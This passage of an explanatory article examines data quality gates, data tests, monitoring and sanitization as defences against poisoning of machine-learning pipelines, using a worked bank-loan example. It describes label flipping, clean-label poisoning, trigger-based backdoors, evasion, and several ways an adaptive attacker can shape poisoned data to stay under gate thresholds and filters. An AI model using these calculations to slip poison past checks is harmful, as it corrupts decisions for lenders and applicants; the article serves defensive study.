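# Data quality gates, data tests and monitoring as defences against manipulated inputs to machine-learning systems

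## What are data quality checks, and why are they proposed as security controls?

Data quality checks are automatic tests that software runs on data before anyone relies on it. They are important in machine learning because a program works out a rule for making predictions (the model) from past examples, so mistakes in the examples become mistakes in the rule. Engineers built the checks to find accidental errors. Security guidance now also recommends them as a defence against deliberate tampering, though it is far from obvious that they can detect it.

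Accidental data errors are mostly mundane. In *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), practitioners describe missing values, duplicate records and numbers that use both commas and periods as decimal marks. Such errors can still be expensive. For *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), Shome, Cruz and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners, some of them in banking and fintech, about moving models from experiments into daily use. One recalled a changed database query that the developers had not mentioned to the operations team. The software didn't crash, but the model's output slowly got worse, and the damage could have come "close to millions of euros". The team then added automatic alerts. Data scientists look at the tables during an experiment, but nobody does once the software runs unattended, and much of the checking that Shome and colleagues describe replaces that manual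 inspection.

### One applicant, two loans

Suppose a bank uses a model to help decide on personal loans. In 2022, Ana applies for €12,000 over three years to renovate a kitchen. Her application enters a pipeline, a chain of programs that moves data from one stage to the next.

The first stage is collection, when a web form records Ana's age, income, employer, debts, the amount and the purpose. *Data Quality Assessments* (2026) points out that software can often apply data rules at the moment of entry, so that a bad record is never created. Some rules concern a single value, for instance that age is a whole number from 18 to 100. Others relate two fields. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025) gives the example that the number of defective items in an order may never exceed the number shipped. The bank's version might be that an applicant's years in a job may never exceed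 their age.

The next step is labelling. A label is the answer the model should learn to predict, here "repaid" or "defaulted". In lending, labels come late, so the bank's accounting system attaches "repaid" to Ana's old application only after she pays her last instalment in 2025.

Her record then joins, say, 50,000 other finished loans in a batch for training, when the program fits the model to the examples. This is the natural place to run a data unit test, an automatic check that a dataset has a stated property. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) defines the test as a set of constraints, C = {c₁, …, cₙ}, and the test rejects a dataset if any constraint fails. A constraint usually applies to a whole column. For example, the bank might require that at least 99% of loans above €10,000 have an income filled in. Engineers commonly list the expected columns, types, ranges and statistics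 in a schema, and they take many of the expected values from a baseline, which is past data treated as normal.

A test only reports a result, but it becomes a quality gate when the pipeline stops if the test fails. One of the practitioners in the interviews wrote tests to "break the pipeline" in this way. The bank may also run data sanitization before training, which removes individual records that look suspicious and keeps the rest of the batch.

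After training, the bank tests the new model on finished loans that it kept out of the training data. It can add a second gate here, this time for the model, so that the new model replaces the old one only if it predicts at least as well.

In 2026 Ana applies again, this time for a car, and the model now makes a prediction about her, a step engineers call inference. Validation before inference checks her application before the model uses it. It can detect an impossible age or an income far outside the baseline, but it has only one record to examine.

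The bank also monitors the system by repeatedly measuring the incoming applications, the model's decisions and, when the labels arrive years later, the model's accuracy. An alarm goes off when these change. Any change over time in the data the model receives is called drift, whatever its cause. In the interviews, someone working with insurance claims described an alert that fired when the system approved fewer claims automatically, which could point to more fraud. This is one of the few worries Shome and colleagues report about dishonest people rather than broken software.

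Each of these checks will sometimes flag harmless data. The share of harmless data that a check flags is its false alarm rate, which limits how strict the bank can be. Chen and colleagues say that when tests are too strict, engineers get tired of alarms and spend costly hours sorting them.

The last step is retraining. Steidl, Felderer and Ramler (2023), in *The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models*, reviewed 151 sources and found that both schedules and alerts can start a new run of the pipeline. Ana's car loan will eventually become a training example, as will everyone else's, so an outsider can influence the bank's model without ever touching its computers.

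### What an attacker needs to be able to do

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes two real attacks on training data. In one, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In the other, someone fed near-identical variants of a ransomware family to the malware service VirusTotal until it misclassified the family. Both attacks relied on the operator continuing to update the model with new samples. Security firms can hardly avoid such updates, because there is far too much new malware for analysts to read. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) cites an estimate of 560,000 new samples a day. The defence it tests is a quality gate, in which a group of models filters out suspicious samples before they reach the training data.

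Poisoning means manipulating the data a model learns from. In its crudest form, label flipping, an attacker might change "defaulted" to "repaid" on a number of old loans, so that the model learns that such borrowers are safe. The attacker has to be able to change labels, which suggests a bank employee, a contractor or an intruder in the database, but doesn't need to see the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that ruining a model this way may require changing the labels on a large percentage of the training examples.

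In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls training examples but leaves the labelling to someone else. For example, a loan broker could send a bank many applications with carefully chosen details and make sure that those loans are repaid. The bank would then correctly label each one "repaid". The broker only needs to be able to submit records that will later be used in training, and to know enough about the model, or a similar one, to choose the details well. This would be slow in lending and would tie up a lot of money, but Vassilev and colleagues regard the attack as a realistic threat where labels are quick and free, as with files that an antivirus program labels automatically.

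A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model through poisoning and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For the bank, the trigger might be an amount of exactly €9,137 together with the purpose "musical instrument". The attacker puts this combination into m of the n training records, and all m carry the label "repaid". The ratio ε = m/n is the poisoning rate. Let F be the trained model, x any application and T(x) the same application with the trigger added. The attacker wants F(T(x)) = "repaid" for every x, however weak the application. They also want F(x) on ordinary applications to be practically the same as it would be without the poisoning. *CatBack* (2025), a study of backdoors in tables that mix numbers and categories, lists this among the requirements for a successful attack.

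This requires the attacker to get records into the training data and later submit an application containing the trigger, although someone who controls the training code can do without the records. Vassilev and colleagues name backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) considered two routes, a dishonest firm that trains the model for the customer and a compromised data source. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), a case study from insurance, a setting close to Ana's bank, argued that altering a single branch's data could be enough, and that the backdoor could be introduced when the model is updated as well as when it is first trained. According to the same study, dropping duplicate rows could hinder the simplest version of the attack, which repeats its samples unmodified.

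A backdoor can leave a model's accuracy on clean data almost unchanged. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) poisoned several kinds of classifier on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Inputs with the trigger got the attacker's label in at least 96.67% of cases under every condition. Accuracy on clean digits changed by at most 1.15 percentage points, and the largest loss on clothing was 3.3 points, with a fifth of the training data poisoned. Label flipping visibly lowered ordinary performance in the same experiments. These experiments used images rather than loan tables, and few attackers will control a fifth of a bank's records. Still, a gate that only checks whether the new model is about as accurate as the old one would have let most of these backdoors pass.

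Attackers also have different goals. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes undermining a model's general performance from causing specific behaviour on some of its inputs. An attack on overall accuracy would make the bank's model useless for everybody, but the attacker has to write or submit a sizeable fraction of the training data, and the damage usually shows in the standard accuracy figures. A targeted attack is meant to get a single application approved, such as one from the attacker's cousin. The attacker must know roughly what the cousin's application will contain and get a few similar records, labelled "repaid", into the training data. The cousin then applies normally, with no trigger. An attack can also target a whole group, such as all applicants from one district. Vassilev and colleagues say the number of poisoned records in such attacks grows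 with the size of the group.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training process alone and alters an input so that the finished model gets it wrong. A risky loan applicant might change the stated purpose, ask for a slightly smaller amount and lengthen the term until the model approves the loan. The attacker only needs to be able to submit an application, but the attack becomes easier if they can see the model's decision, and easier still if they can see its score or its complete inner workings. Recent methods that rely only on the model's answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A branch manager would not allow that many attempts, but an online quote calculator might. Applicants also cannot change everything about themselves, and research on tabular data takes this into account. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites work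 on fraud detection that marks some variables as ones the attacker cannot change.

Some newer models for tables read a set of labelled examples each time they make a prediction. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* describes an attack that plants its trigger in those examples, so anyone who can write to the set can poison the model without retraining it.

### Accidental errors and chosen errors

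All the checks at Ana's bank would have been running during these attacks, but they might have offered little protection. One plausible rule is that the quality gate blocks any training batch whose share of defaulted loans is more than two percentage points from the 8% baseline. Suppose the label feed has broken twenty times, each time filling the column with only "repaid", and the gate blocked all twenty batches.

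Suppose an attacker with write access to the labels learns or guesses the rule. A batch of 50,000 loans contains about 4,000 defaults, and the gate accepts as few as 3,000. The attacker can relabel up to 1,000 bad loans as good, a quarter of all the defaults, and the batch still passes. If they also relabel an equal number of good loans as bad, the default share stays the same, so this rule doesn't limit how many labels they can change. The record of twenty out of twenty was genuine, but it has no bearing on this case.

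A check's record against accidental errors does not measure its strength against attack. Accidental errors do not depend on the check, so past incidents give a fair estimate of how often such errors will fall outside its limits. An adaptive attacker knows or guesses the checks and shapes the data to pass them. Security against such an attacker depends on whether any harmful data can satisfy all the constraints together, and on how harmful the worst of those data are. Neither can be determined by counting past accidents.

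The presence of an attacker also changes what happens when a team repairs its checks. According to Chen and colleagues, engineers mostly add data unit tests after bad data cause trouble in production. They fix the data by hand, then add a constraint to prevent the same problem from recurring. This is sensible against accidents, because the new constraint does not influence how the feed fails next. An attacker, however, will look for a way around it. Vassilev and colleagues describe this pattern in research on evasion, where defences that did well against weak attackers later failed against stronger ones. They ask for every new defence to be tested against attacks designed to defeat it.

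The line between accidental errors and attacks is not always sharp, because accidents can be systematic, as when a form loses the income of self-employed applicants only. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) contrasts poisoning, which tries to escape detection and need not look like any realistic data error, with its own tool, SAVAGE, which searches for realistic errors (missing values, wrong labels, skewed selection) that do serious damage. A team can therefore look for the worst case even if it expects no attacker.

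Not every attacker is adaptive. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the optimisation methods common in the research literature. A loan applicant who adds a zero to their income is using a similarly simple method, and an ordinary range check may well stop them.

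This is much of the reason for using the checks as security controls. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies, recommends them alongside cryptographic signatures and provenance, the record of where data came from and who changed them. The checks need little enough computation to run on billions of rows, and the large cloud providers already include them in their data services, as Chen and colleagues note, so a bank may only have to switch them on. They also make an attacker do more work, because the attacker has to find out the checks' limits and keep the manipulated data within them.

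## How do data tests and quality gates decide what to let through?

A data unit test can measure a property of a single record, a property of a whole batch, or the difference between a batch and the baseline. What a gate lets through depends on which properties the engineers measure and how tightly they set the limits.

### A schema for the bank's loans

The simplest tests apply to one value or one row, like the rules on age and years in a job in the bank's web form. Others require a value to come from a fixed list. *CTML* (Ahmed, 2026), a framework for the continuous testing of machine-learning systems, gives the example of country codes, which must belong to the international standard. A rule can also be conditional. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018), which describes Amazon's open-source testing tool Deequ, includes the example that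 if a product is a T-shirt, its size must be S, M or L.

Such rules check only that a value is possible, so a false value can pass them. Schelter and colleagues distinguish syntactic accuracy from semantic accuracy. If a shop's table lists a red shirt as "blue", the entry is syntactically accurate, because blue is a colour, but semantically inaccurate. An applicant who earns €24,000 and enters €42,000 produces the same kind of error.

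Engineers can also weaken these rules without meaning to. *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2021 review by Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues, points out that teams often fill gaps with valid-looking values to keep a pipeline running, so the missing data pass the checks. Teams also store numbers as plain text, because any value can be text and the type check then never fails.

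A batch test reduces a column to one number. Deequ computes completeness as the share of rows in which the column has a value, and compliance as the share of rows that satisfy a given condition. It has two measures for repeated values. Distinctness is the number of different values divided by the number of rows, and uniqueness is the share of those different values that occur exactly once. A column with the entries A, A and B has a distinctness of 2/3 and a uniqueness of 1/2.

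Tests against a baseline also need a record of earlier batches. In one of Schelter and colleagues' examples, Deequ issues a warning if the number of new rows is more than three standard deviations from its past mean, and an error if it is more than four. Suppose the bank's batches average 50,000 loans with a standard deviation of 1,500. An attacker could add 4,000 records to an average batch without causing a warning.

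A short schema for the bank's training data might look like this:

| Column | Rule for each row | Rule for the whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| Loan number | Text | No duplicates |
| Age | Whole number from 18 to 100 | None missing |
| Years in job | 0 or more, and no more than age | At most 5% missing |
| Income | €0 to €500,000 a year | At most 1% missing among loans above €10,000 |
| Amount | €1,000 to €50,000 | None missing |
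| Purpose | Car, renovation, furniture, musical instrument or other | No share more than 1 percentage point from the baseline |
| Outcome | Repaid or defaulted | Default share within 2 points of 8% |

The March batch of 50,000 finished loans passes. Every row satisfies the row rules, 0.6% of the loans above €10,000 lack an income, and 7.7% of borrowers defaulted. Among loan purposes, the share for "car" changed most, from 35% in the baseline to 35.6%.

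Before the April batch, someone updates the program that exports finished loans and introduces three bugs. The program now writes −1 when the length of an applicant's employment in their job is unknown, which happens in 3,100 rows. It drops the income of self-employed applicants, so 4% of the loans above €10,000 have no income recorded. It also fails to recognise some abbreviations and puts those loans under "other", which rises from 16% to 23% of loans.

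A row rule catches the −1 entries. The schema allows an individual income to be missing, so only the batch rule catches the second bug. Only a comparison with the baseline catches the third, because "other" is a valid purpose and 23% would be a plausible share for it. The default share, at 8.2%, passes, but one failed rule is enough to stop the batch. The bank could instead drop the 3,100 faulty rows and keep the rest, which would be a simple form of data sanitization.

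The second gate, which checks the new model, would probably not have caught these bugs. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) explain in *Moving Fast With Broken Data* that the examples a team holds back for testing are likely to have the same faults as the training data, so the retrained model still scores well on them. The same applies to poisoning if the bank takes its test loans from the poisoned batch.

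### Comparing training data with live data

Google ran a system of this kind across more than 700 machine-learning pipelines in 2019. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck and colleagues, 2019) reports that hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day. The paper illustrates the need for it with a real outage. A request for data began to fail in some cases and returned the error code −1. The column held whole numbers, so −1 was accepted as a valid value. The model trained every day on the previous day's data, so it soon learned from the error codes and got worse on the affected cases.

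For each new batch, Google's system computes statistics, such as how often each value occurs, and compares them with a schema. If something doesn't match, it alerts the engineer on duty. The software writes the first version of the schema from existing data, and engineers then review changes and keep old versions, as they would with program code. When a batch contains an unknown value, the system suggests adding it to the schema, but a person has to approve the addition. If "solar panels" turned up among the bank's loan purposes, an employee would have to decide whether it was a new product or a mistake. Breck and colleagues report that schemas needed few edits and that teams fixed most of the anomalies the system found in a 30-day period. Against an attacker, the approval step depends on who may approve changes and how well they can recognise a planted value.

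The system also uses the schema to test the training program. It generates random records that the schema permits and runs the program on them for a few training steps. For example, a schema that only requires whole numbers allows zeros and negative numbers, so a program that takes the logarithm of that column will fail. About 6% of these runs produced an error, either because the program's code relied on a wrong assumption or because the schema was too loose.

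Google's servers also log samples of serving data, the inputs that a model receives in daily use, and the validation system compares them with the training data. One comparison matches the two copies of a record and checks them column by column. At the bank, this would catch a change in Ana's income from €30,000 in her 2022 application to €45,000 in her training record. Google built the comparison to find bugs, but it could also reveal that someone altered stored records between application and training, provided the log includes those records and the intruder can't change the log too. It can't detect a dishonest broker's false details, because they are the same in both copies. It also doesn't cover labels, which arrive years later.

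The other comparison concerns whole distributions. Statisticians have many ways to measure how far apart two distributions are, but Google's product teams found it hard to understand measures such as Kullback–Leibler divergence and to choose limits for them. Google settled on the largest change in the share of any single value:

d = max_i |p_i − q_i|

Here p_i is the share of value i in one dataset and q_i its share in the other. Applied to the purposes in the bank's April batch, it gives:

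| Purpose | Baseline | April batch | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 35% | 31% | 4 |
| Renovation | 28% | 26% | 2 |
| Furniture | 20% | 19% | 1 |
| Musical instrument | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Other | 16% | 23% | 7 |

The distance d is 7 points, and the alarm can show "other" as the value to investigate. In Google's outage, it would have shown −1. Breck and colleagues give "allow changes of up to 1% for each value" as an example limit, and the bank's schema uses the same limit.

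### Limits that software suggests

Deequ's users choose their own limits and combine constraints from a long list. Most constraints check shares, ranges and averages, but one comes closer to checking whether values are true. For this constraint, Deequ trains a model to predict one column from others, and users can require, for instance, that postcode and city predict the country with 99% precision. This precision is also a single number for the whole column, so a small share of false countries can still pass.

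Writing constraints for hundreds of columns is slow. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, a 2018 workshop paper, describes tools that profile a dataset and suggest constraints from the result to speed this up. The documentation for PyDeequ, the Python version of Deequ, lists constraint suggestion as one of four main components.

Suggested constraints are often too strict and too loose at the same time. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an invented travel company that uses Deequ's suggestions to check its nightly booking data. On the first night the data pass, but a program that emails discounts crashes because a completed booking has no email address. On the second night the test rejects the data because of the location "GER" and the guest category 3. The engineers find that both values are rare but valid, so they let the data through. The program that trains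 a model then crashes because it divides by the standard deviation of revenue, which is zero that night.

The software suggests constraints by inferring from a sample what is normal. If the sample already contains poisoned records, the suggested limits will tend to be wide enough to let more of them through.

### False alarms at Instagram

Meta already had schema checks and constraints like Deequ's when Shankar and colleagues began working there, but these did not single out the faults that harmed its models. Engineers used to receive an alert whenever the share of filled-in values in a column fell by more than 30%. There were so many false alarms that they silenced the alerts and eventually gave up on the method. The datasets had tens of thousands of columns, and on almost any day some were broken without doing much harm.

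Shankar and colleagues proposed partition summarization, which stores a short statistical summary of each partition (one day's data) and compares a new day with many earlier days individually. Older methods compared it only with the previous day or with one average of the whole past. For example, a Saturday's click count may look odd next to Friday's but normal next to the previous Saturday's.

Their own method, GATE, begins with six statistics for every column: the share of filled-in values, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of different values, the share of the commonest value, and a measure of how far the distribution has moved since the day before. It converts each statistic Q into a z-score,

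z = (Q today − mean of Q over the past week) / (standard deviation of Q over the past week)

which expresses the change in units of the column's usual variation. GATE then groups columns that normally rise and fall together and averages the sizes of the z-scores within each group. Finally, it measures how far today's averages are from those of the most similar earlier days that had no known fault, and raises an alarm if the distance is too large.

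Grouping columns prevents one fault from setting off hundreds of alarms, but it also dilutes a change in a single column. If one column in a group of 50 has an extreme z-score of 10 and the other 49 have typical values around 0.8, the average is only about 0.98. This doesn't matter much for a bug in the app's sound, which affects many columns at once (GATE helped engineers trace a fault of this kind), but an attacker may need to change only one or two columns.

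Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on about a month of data from each of two Instagram pipelines, each with at least 20,000 columns. They set each method's limit so that it caught 90% of the bad days, then compared precision, the share of alarms that were justified. Their best method, usually GATE, had on average 2.9 times the precision of an earlier method by Redyuk and colleagues on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so an average ratio of 2.9 means that at some level of severity, at most about a third of the older method's alarms were justified. However, the test was short, and the first dataset had only about five bad days on the strictest definition.

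The definition of a bad day is a bigger problem for security. Shankar and colleagues counted a day as bad if the model's errors increased, its probabilities became unreliable, or users clicked less, in each case by more than a set amount. That makes sense for Instagram, where engineers only want to hear about faults that affect the product. But a successful backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so a day with backdoored data would count as good and an alarm about it would count as false.

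### Tests written for one task

Another way to reduce false alarms is to test only what the program that receives the data needs. The workshop paper on Deequ listed tests for particular kinds of model as future work. PrismaDV, which Chen and colleagues published in 2026, generates tests for a particular program. A language model reads the program's code, finds the columns it uses, and lists what the code assumes about them, for example that every completed booking has an email address. It then turns each assumption into a constraint. PrismaDV discards any constraint that doesn't hold on a sample of existing data. This is sensible if the sample is clean, but if it contains poisoned records, PrismaDV would discard the constraints that exclude them.

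Chen and colleagues evaluated PrismaDV on five datasets and 60 programs, which they had produced with a language model and checked by hand. They damaged each dataset in 25 ways and recorded which programs crashed or had their assumptions violated. Of the 1,500 combinations of a program and a damaged batch, the damage was harmless in 827 and harmful in 673.

| Method | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases missed |
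|---|---|---|
| Deequ, suggested constraints | 693 (84%) | 113 (17%) |
| Google's open-source library, inferred schema | 475 (57%) | 217 (32%) |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 276 (33%) | 140 (21%) |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 230 (28%) | 195 (29%) |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 (14%) | 305 (45%) |

PrismaDV with GPT-5 has the best overall score in the paper, an F1 of 77.4% against 24.2% for Deequ. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the relevant cases that a method finds. Here the relevant cases must be the harmless ones, because the recall of 86.6% matches the share of harmless cases that passed. The last column of the table, the share of harmful cases missed, is more important for a team worried about bad data, and PrismaDV with GPT-5 does worst on it. Deequ misses far fewer harmful cases, but only by rejecting most of what it receives, and few teams would keep such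 a test switched on. All the damage in this benchmark imitated accidents, so an attacker who studied the constraints could expect to get more harmful data through than these miss rates suggest.

PrismaDV can also learn from past runs. When a constraint fails but the program runs successfully, an optimizer treats the failure as a false alarm and rewrites the language model's instructions accordingly. This raised the average F1 on new batches from 67.7% to 72.8%. It could go wrong under attack, because training on poisoned data normally runs without errors. If a constraint correctly flagged a poisoned batch, but an engineer overrode it and training succeeded, the optimizer would treat the flag as a false alarm and might weaken the constraint.

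*Will This Data Break My Task?* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) presents an interactive version that lets people correct such mistakes more easily. The software links every constraint to the assumption behind it and to the relevant lines of code. An engineer can edit an assumption in plain English, for example by adding a missing status to a list, and the software rewrites the constraint. When a batch fails, the pipeline quarantines it until someone has looked at it.

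Commercial and open-source tools have adopted little of this so far. *Evaluating Data Quality Tools* (Rehberger, Hütter and colleagues, 2026) compared six tools using the vendors' websites and documentation, without running the software. Two commercial products, Informatica and Ataccama, used language models to write rules. None used one to check the data themselves, although such a check might reveal values that are permissible but make no sense.

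The comparison also covered duplicates, such as the repeated records of a simple backdoor attack. All three commercial tools could find similar records, but the open-source ones, Deequ, Great Expectations and Evidently, found only exact duplicates, so an attacker could get around them by making the loan amounts differ by a euro. Rehberger and colleagues also found that no open-source tool reported how uncertain its results were. A default share of 8% therefore looks the same whether it comes from 200 loans or 200,000, although with 200 loans it could easily be several points off by chance.

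### How far an attacker can move a batch

Suppose an attacker replaces a share e of the records in a batch, changing the share of car loans from p to q. This share rises most, to p + e, if none of the replaced records was a car loan and all the new ones are. It falls most, to p − e, in the reverse case. So |q − p| ≤ e. The same bound holds for any yes-or-no property of a record, including "the amount is at most €10,000", so it applies to cumulative shares as well as categories.

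Adding records leads to the same limit. If the added records make up a share e of the enlarged batch, and r is the share of car loans among them, then q = (1 − e)p + er. So q − p = e(r − p), which cannot be larger than e.

So Google's distance d between the clean and the poisoned batch is at most e in every column. Under a limit of 1 percentage point, an attacker who controls 400 of the bank's 50,000 records, or 0.8%, cannot set off the alarm alone, whatever they write in those records. But the bank compares the batch with a baseline, so if the share of car loans has already risen by 0.6 points for ordinary reasons, another 0.8 points would exceed the limit. To avoid this, a careful attacker would choose values whose shares have not changed, or have moved in the opposite direction from the change the attack would cause.

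A single record can, however, shift an average a long way. One income of €1 trillion would raise the mean of 50,000 records by €20 million. The row rules prevent this. If they require every income to lie between €0 and €500,000, replacing a share e of the records moves the mean by at most e × €500,000, or €5,000 when e is 1%. The same cap applies to the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the total area between two cumulative curves. Shankar and colleagues found this distance to be the best of the distribution tests they tried.

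A fixed limit such as Google's 1% takes no account of chance. Statistical tests do, and Ahmed's framework includes a common one, the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every amount x, it compares the share of loans up to x in one batch with the share in the other. The test statistic D is the largest of these gaps. If both batches have n rows and come from the same distribution, D exceeds

1.358 × √(2/n)

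in only about 5% of cases, so a team that tests at the 5% level raises an alarm above this critical value.

An attacker who controls 1% of the records can create a gap of at most D = 0.01, and only by making the poison as visible as possible, for example by replacing only loans below €10,000 with loans above €40,000. Setting 1.358 × √(2/n) equal to 0.01 gives n = 2 × (1.358/0.01)² ≈ 36,900, so even this attack reaches the critical value only when each batch has about 37,000 rows. This assumes that the batches are otherwise identical. In practice, random differences between them will sometimes set off the alarm in smaller batches and sometimes mask the attack in larger ones.

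| Rows in each batch | Critical value of D | Equivalent number of records |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.1% | 61 |
| 10,000 | 1.9% | 192 |
| 50,000 | 0.86% | 429 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19% | 1,921 |

Larger batches let the test detect a smaller share of manipulated records, but the number an attacker can include without exceeding the test's critical value still grows with the square root of the batch size. The bank would need about 3.7 million rows per batch to detect a shift of 0.1%.

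The formula probably also explains why this test caused so many false alarms at Meta. Shankar and colleagues complained that it could react strongly when only 1% of the values were outliers, which hardly affects a model. By this reasoning, the gap cannot then exceed 1%, but with 10 million rows the critical value is 0.06%, so almost any real change is significant. An engineer maintaining a recommendation system will want to ignore a 1% change, while someone looking for poisoned data would want to investigate it.

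Ahmed's framework tests each column separately, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of columns. With 20 unrelated columns and a 5% level for each, about 64% of harmless batches would fail at least one test. The bank could reduce this to roughly 5% by testing each column at the 0.25% level, but a 1% shift would then reach the critical value only at about 67,000 rows.

The bank could also compare smaller groups, such as car loans of a certain size in a certain region. If it divides its 50,000 loans into 400 groups of 125, the critical value within a group is about 17%, or some 21 records. An attacker who needs all their records in one group could then use far fewer than the 429 in the table. But the bank would run 400 tests on every column, and at the 5% level about 20 would fail in an ordinary month. Many real groups would also be much smaller than 125.

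All these figures describe the most visible attack. If an attacker relabels equal numbers of good and bad loans, the default share stays the same, as do the shares in every other column. Comparing columns one at a time would not detect the change. Deequ can measure correlation and mutual information between two columns, which change if the relabelling follows a pattern. But a table with 20 columns has 190 pairs to test, and 1,140 combinations of three.

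## Can checks on training data remove poisoned examples?

The batch tests described so far accept or reject 50,000 loans together. Data sanitization examines each training record, usually across all its columns at once, and drops the suspicious ones. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain why this should work in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. A poisoned record that looks just like the clean ones will hardly change what the model learns, so an attacker has to write records that differ from the clean data. Removing outliers (records unlike most of the others) should therefore remove the poison too. Sanitization works fairly well against attackers who don't plan for it, but much less well against those who do.

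### Voting and rejecting harmful records

In 2008, Cretu and colleagues introduced the term data sanitization to machine learning in work on unlabelled network traffic. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the method trains several models on different subsets of the traffic and has them vote on what to remove. It also uses each record's arrival time, assuming that an attack appears only in short stretches of a long recording. Models trained on the other stretches can outvote the few that learned from the attack. At the bank, this might expose someone who submits 500 strange applications in one week, but a broker who submits five a week for two years would contaminate nearly every period.

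In the same year, Nelson and colleagues poisoned a spam filter with spam that contained long sequences of words from ordinary emails. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked more legitimate messages. Their defence, RONI (Reject on Negative Impact), excludes a training example if adding it makes the model less accurate. RONI takes a lot of computing, because the bank would have to measure the effect of 50,000 loans one by one. It also wouldn't help much against the musical-instrument backdoor, since the poisoned records leave accuracy on ordinary loans almost unchanged.

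RONI needs a set of trusted data for its comparison. To build one, the bank might have employees check 1,000 old loans against the signed contracts and account statements. Koh and colleagues point out that a team with enough trusted data could train on that data alone. In 2018 it was an open question whether a small trusted set could stop an attacker without also rejecting unusual but honest records. An attacker who gets a few records into the trusted set is particularly dangerous. Instead of using a trusted set, the bank could train a detector on past fraud, but the next attacker's records may look nothing like the last one's.

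### A limit on the remaining damage

A filter doesn't have to find every poisoned record if the ones it misses can't do much harm. In 2017, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang found a way to calculate a limit on that harm for a given dataset.

Training chooses the model's parameters θ so that the average loss is small. The loss ℓ(θ; x, y) is a penalty for a wrong or hesitant prediction on record x with label y. Suppose the attacker adds ε poisoned records for every clean one, and let F be the set of records that the filter lets through. Leaving aside a term that keeps the parameters small, the trained model θ̂ satisfies

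L_clean(θ̂) ≤ L_clean(θ̂) + ε · L_poison(θ̂) ≤ min_θ [ L_clean(θ) + ε · max_{(x,y) in F} ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

The first inequality holds because a loss is never negative. The second holds because training minimises the middle expression, and no poisoned record that passes the filter can have a higher loss than the worst record in F. The right-hand side doesn't depend on which records the attacker picks, so a team can compute it before any attack. If future applicants resemble the clean training data, the model's average loss on them should be close to L_clean, and the limit applies to them as well.

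The calculation needs clean data, which the bank may not be sure it has, and it treats F as fixed. For small amounts of poison, the limit was low enough to show that simple classifiers were protected on two image datasets, but not on two text datasets. With 30 poisoned records for every 100 clean ones, the protection failed on images too. Steinhardt and colleagues used the poison to shift the class averages that one of the filters relied on, and raised the error on handwritten digits by 39 percentage points.

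### Five ways to score a record

Koh and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could get past a wider range of filters with far less poison. Their main classifier was a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each feature of a record by a weight, adds the results and classifies the record by the sign of the sum. Each filter scored every record by how unusual it was and removed the highest-scoring 5% of each class.

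| Filter | Score of a record x with label y | A loan that might score high |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | ‖x − μ_y‖, the distance from the average record of its class | A huge loan to someone with a huge income |
| Slab | abs[(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)], which counts only the direction from one class average to the other | A loan marked "repaid" that resembles a typical default |
| Loss | ℓ(θ; x, y), where θ is a model trained on all the data | A loan whose label contradicts the model's prediction |
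| SVD | ‖x − Px‖, where Px is the part of x that the dataset's main patterns explain | A loan that breaks the usual relation between income, debts and amount |
| k-NN | The distance from x to its fifth-nearest neighbour | A loan unlike any other |

Here μ_y is the average of all records with label y, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two classes.

The L2 and slab filters can rank the same loans differently. Suppose the bank uses only income and debts, both in units of €10,000. The average repaid loan is at (3, 1) and the average default at (2, 2). Someone with an income of €50,000 and debts of €30,000 repays a loan. This record is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 from the average repaid loan, but its slab score is 0 because the extra income and the extra debts cancel out. Another record is at (2, 2), the same point as the average default, but is labelled "repaid". Its distance from the average repaid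 loan is 1.4 and its slab score is 2. So L2 gives the honest high earner a higher score than the record that may well have a flipped label, and slab does the opposite.

A filter that drops a fixed 5% of each class removes good records even when nothing is poisoned. In a clean batch with 46,000 repaid loans and 4,000 defaults, it removes 2,300 repaid loans and 200 defaults, a false alarm rate of 5%. The filter also works badly when one class is small. An attacker could add 1,111 false defaults to the batch without breaking the bank's rule on the default share. The filter would then drop about 256 of the 5,111 records labelled "defaulted". Even if all of those were false, about 855 false defaults would remain.

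### Poison that fits the filters

The attacker in this experiment has to solve an optimisation problem. Let D_c be the clean training data and D_p the poison. The attacker chooses D_p to

maximise L(θ̂; test data)

subject to three conditions:

- |D_p| = ε|D_c|, so the amount of poison is limited
- every record in D_p lies in F, so the filter lets it through
- θ̂ minimises the training loss on D_c and D_p together

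The last condition makes the problem hard because any change to the poison changes the trained model, and the attacker benefits only through that model.

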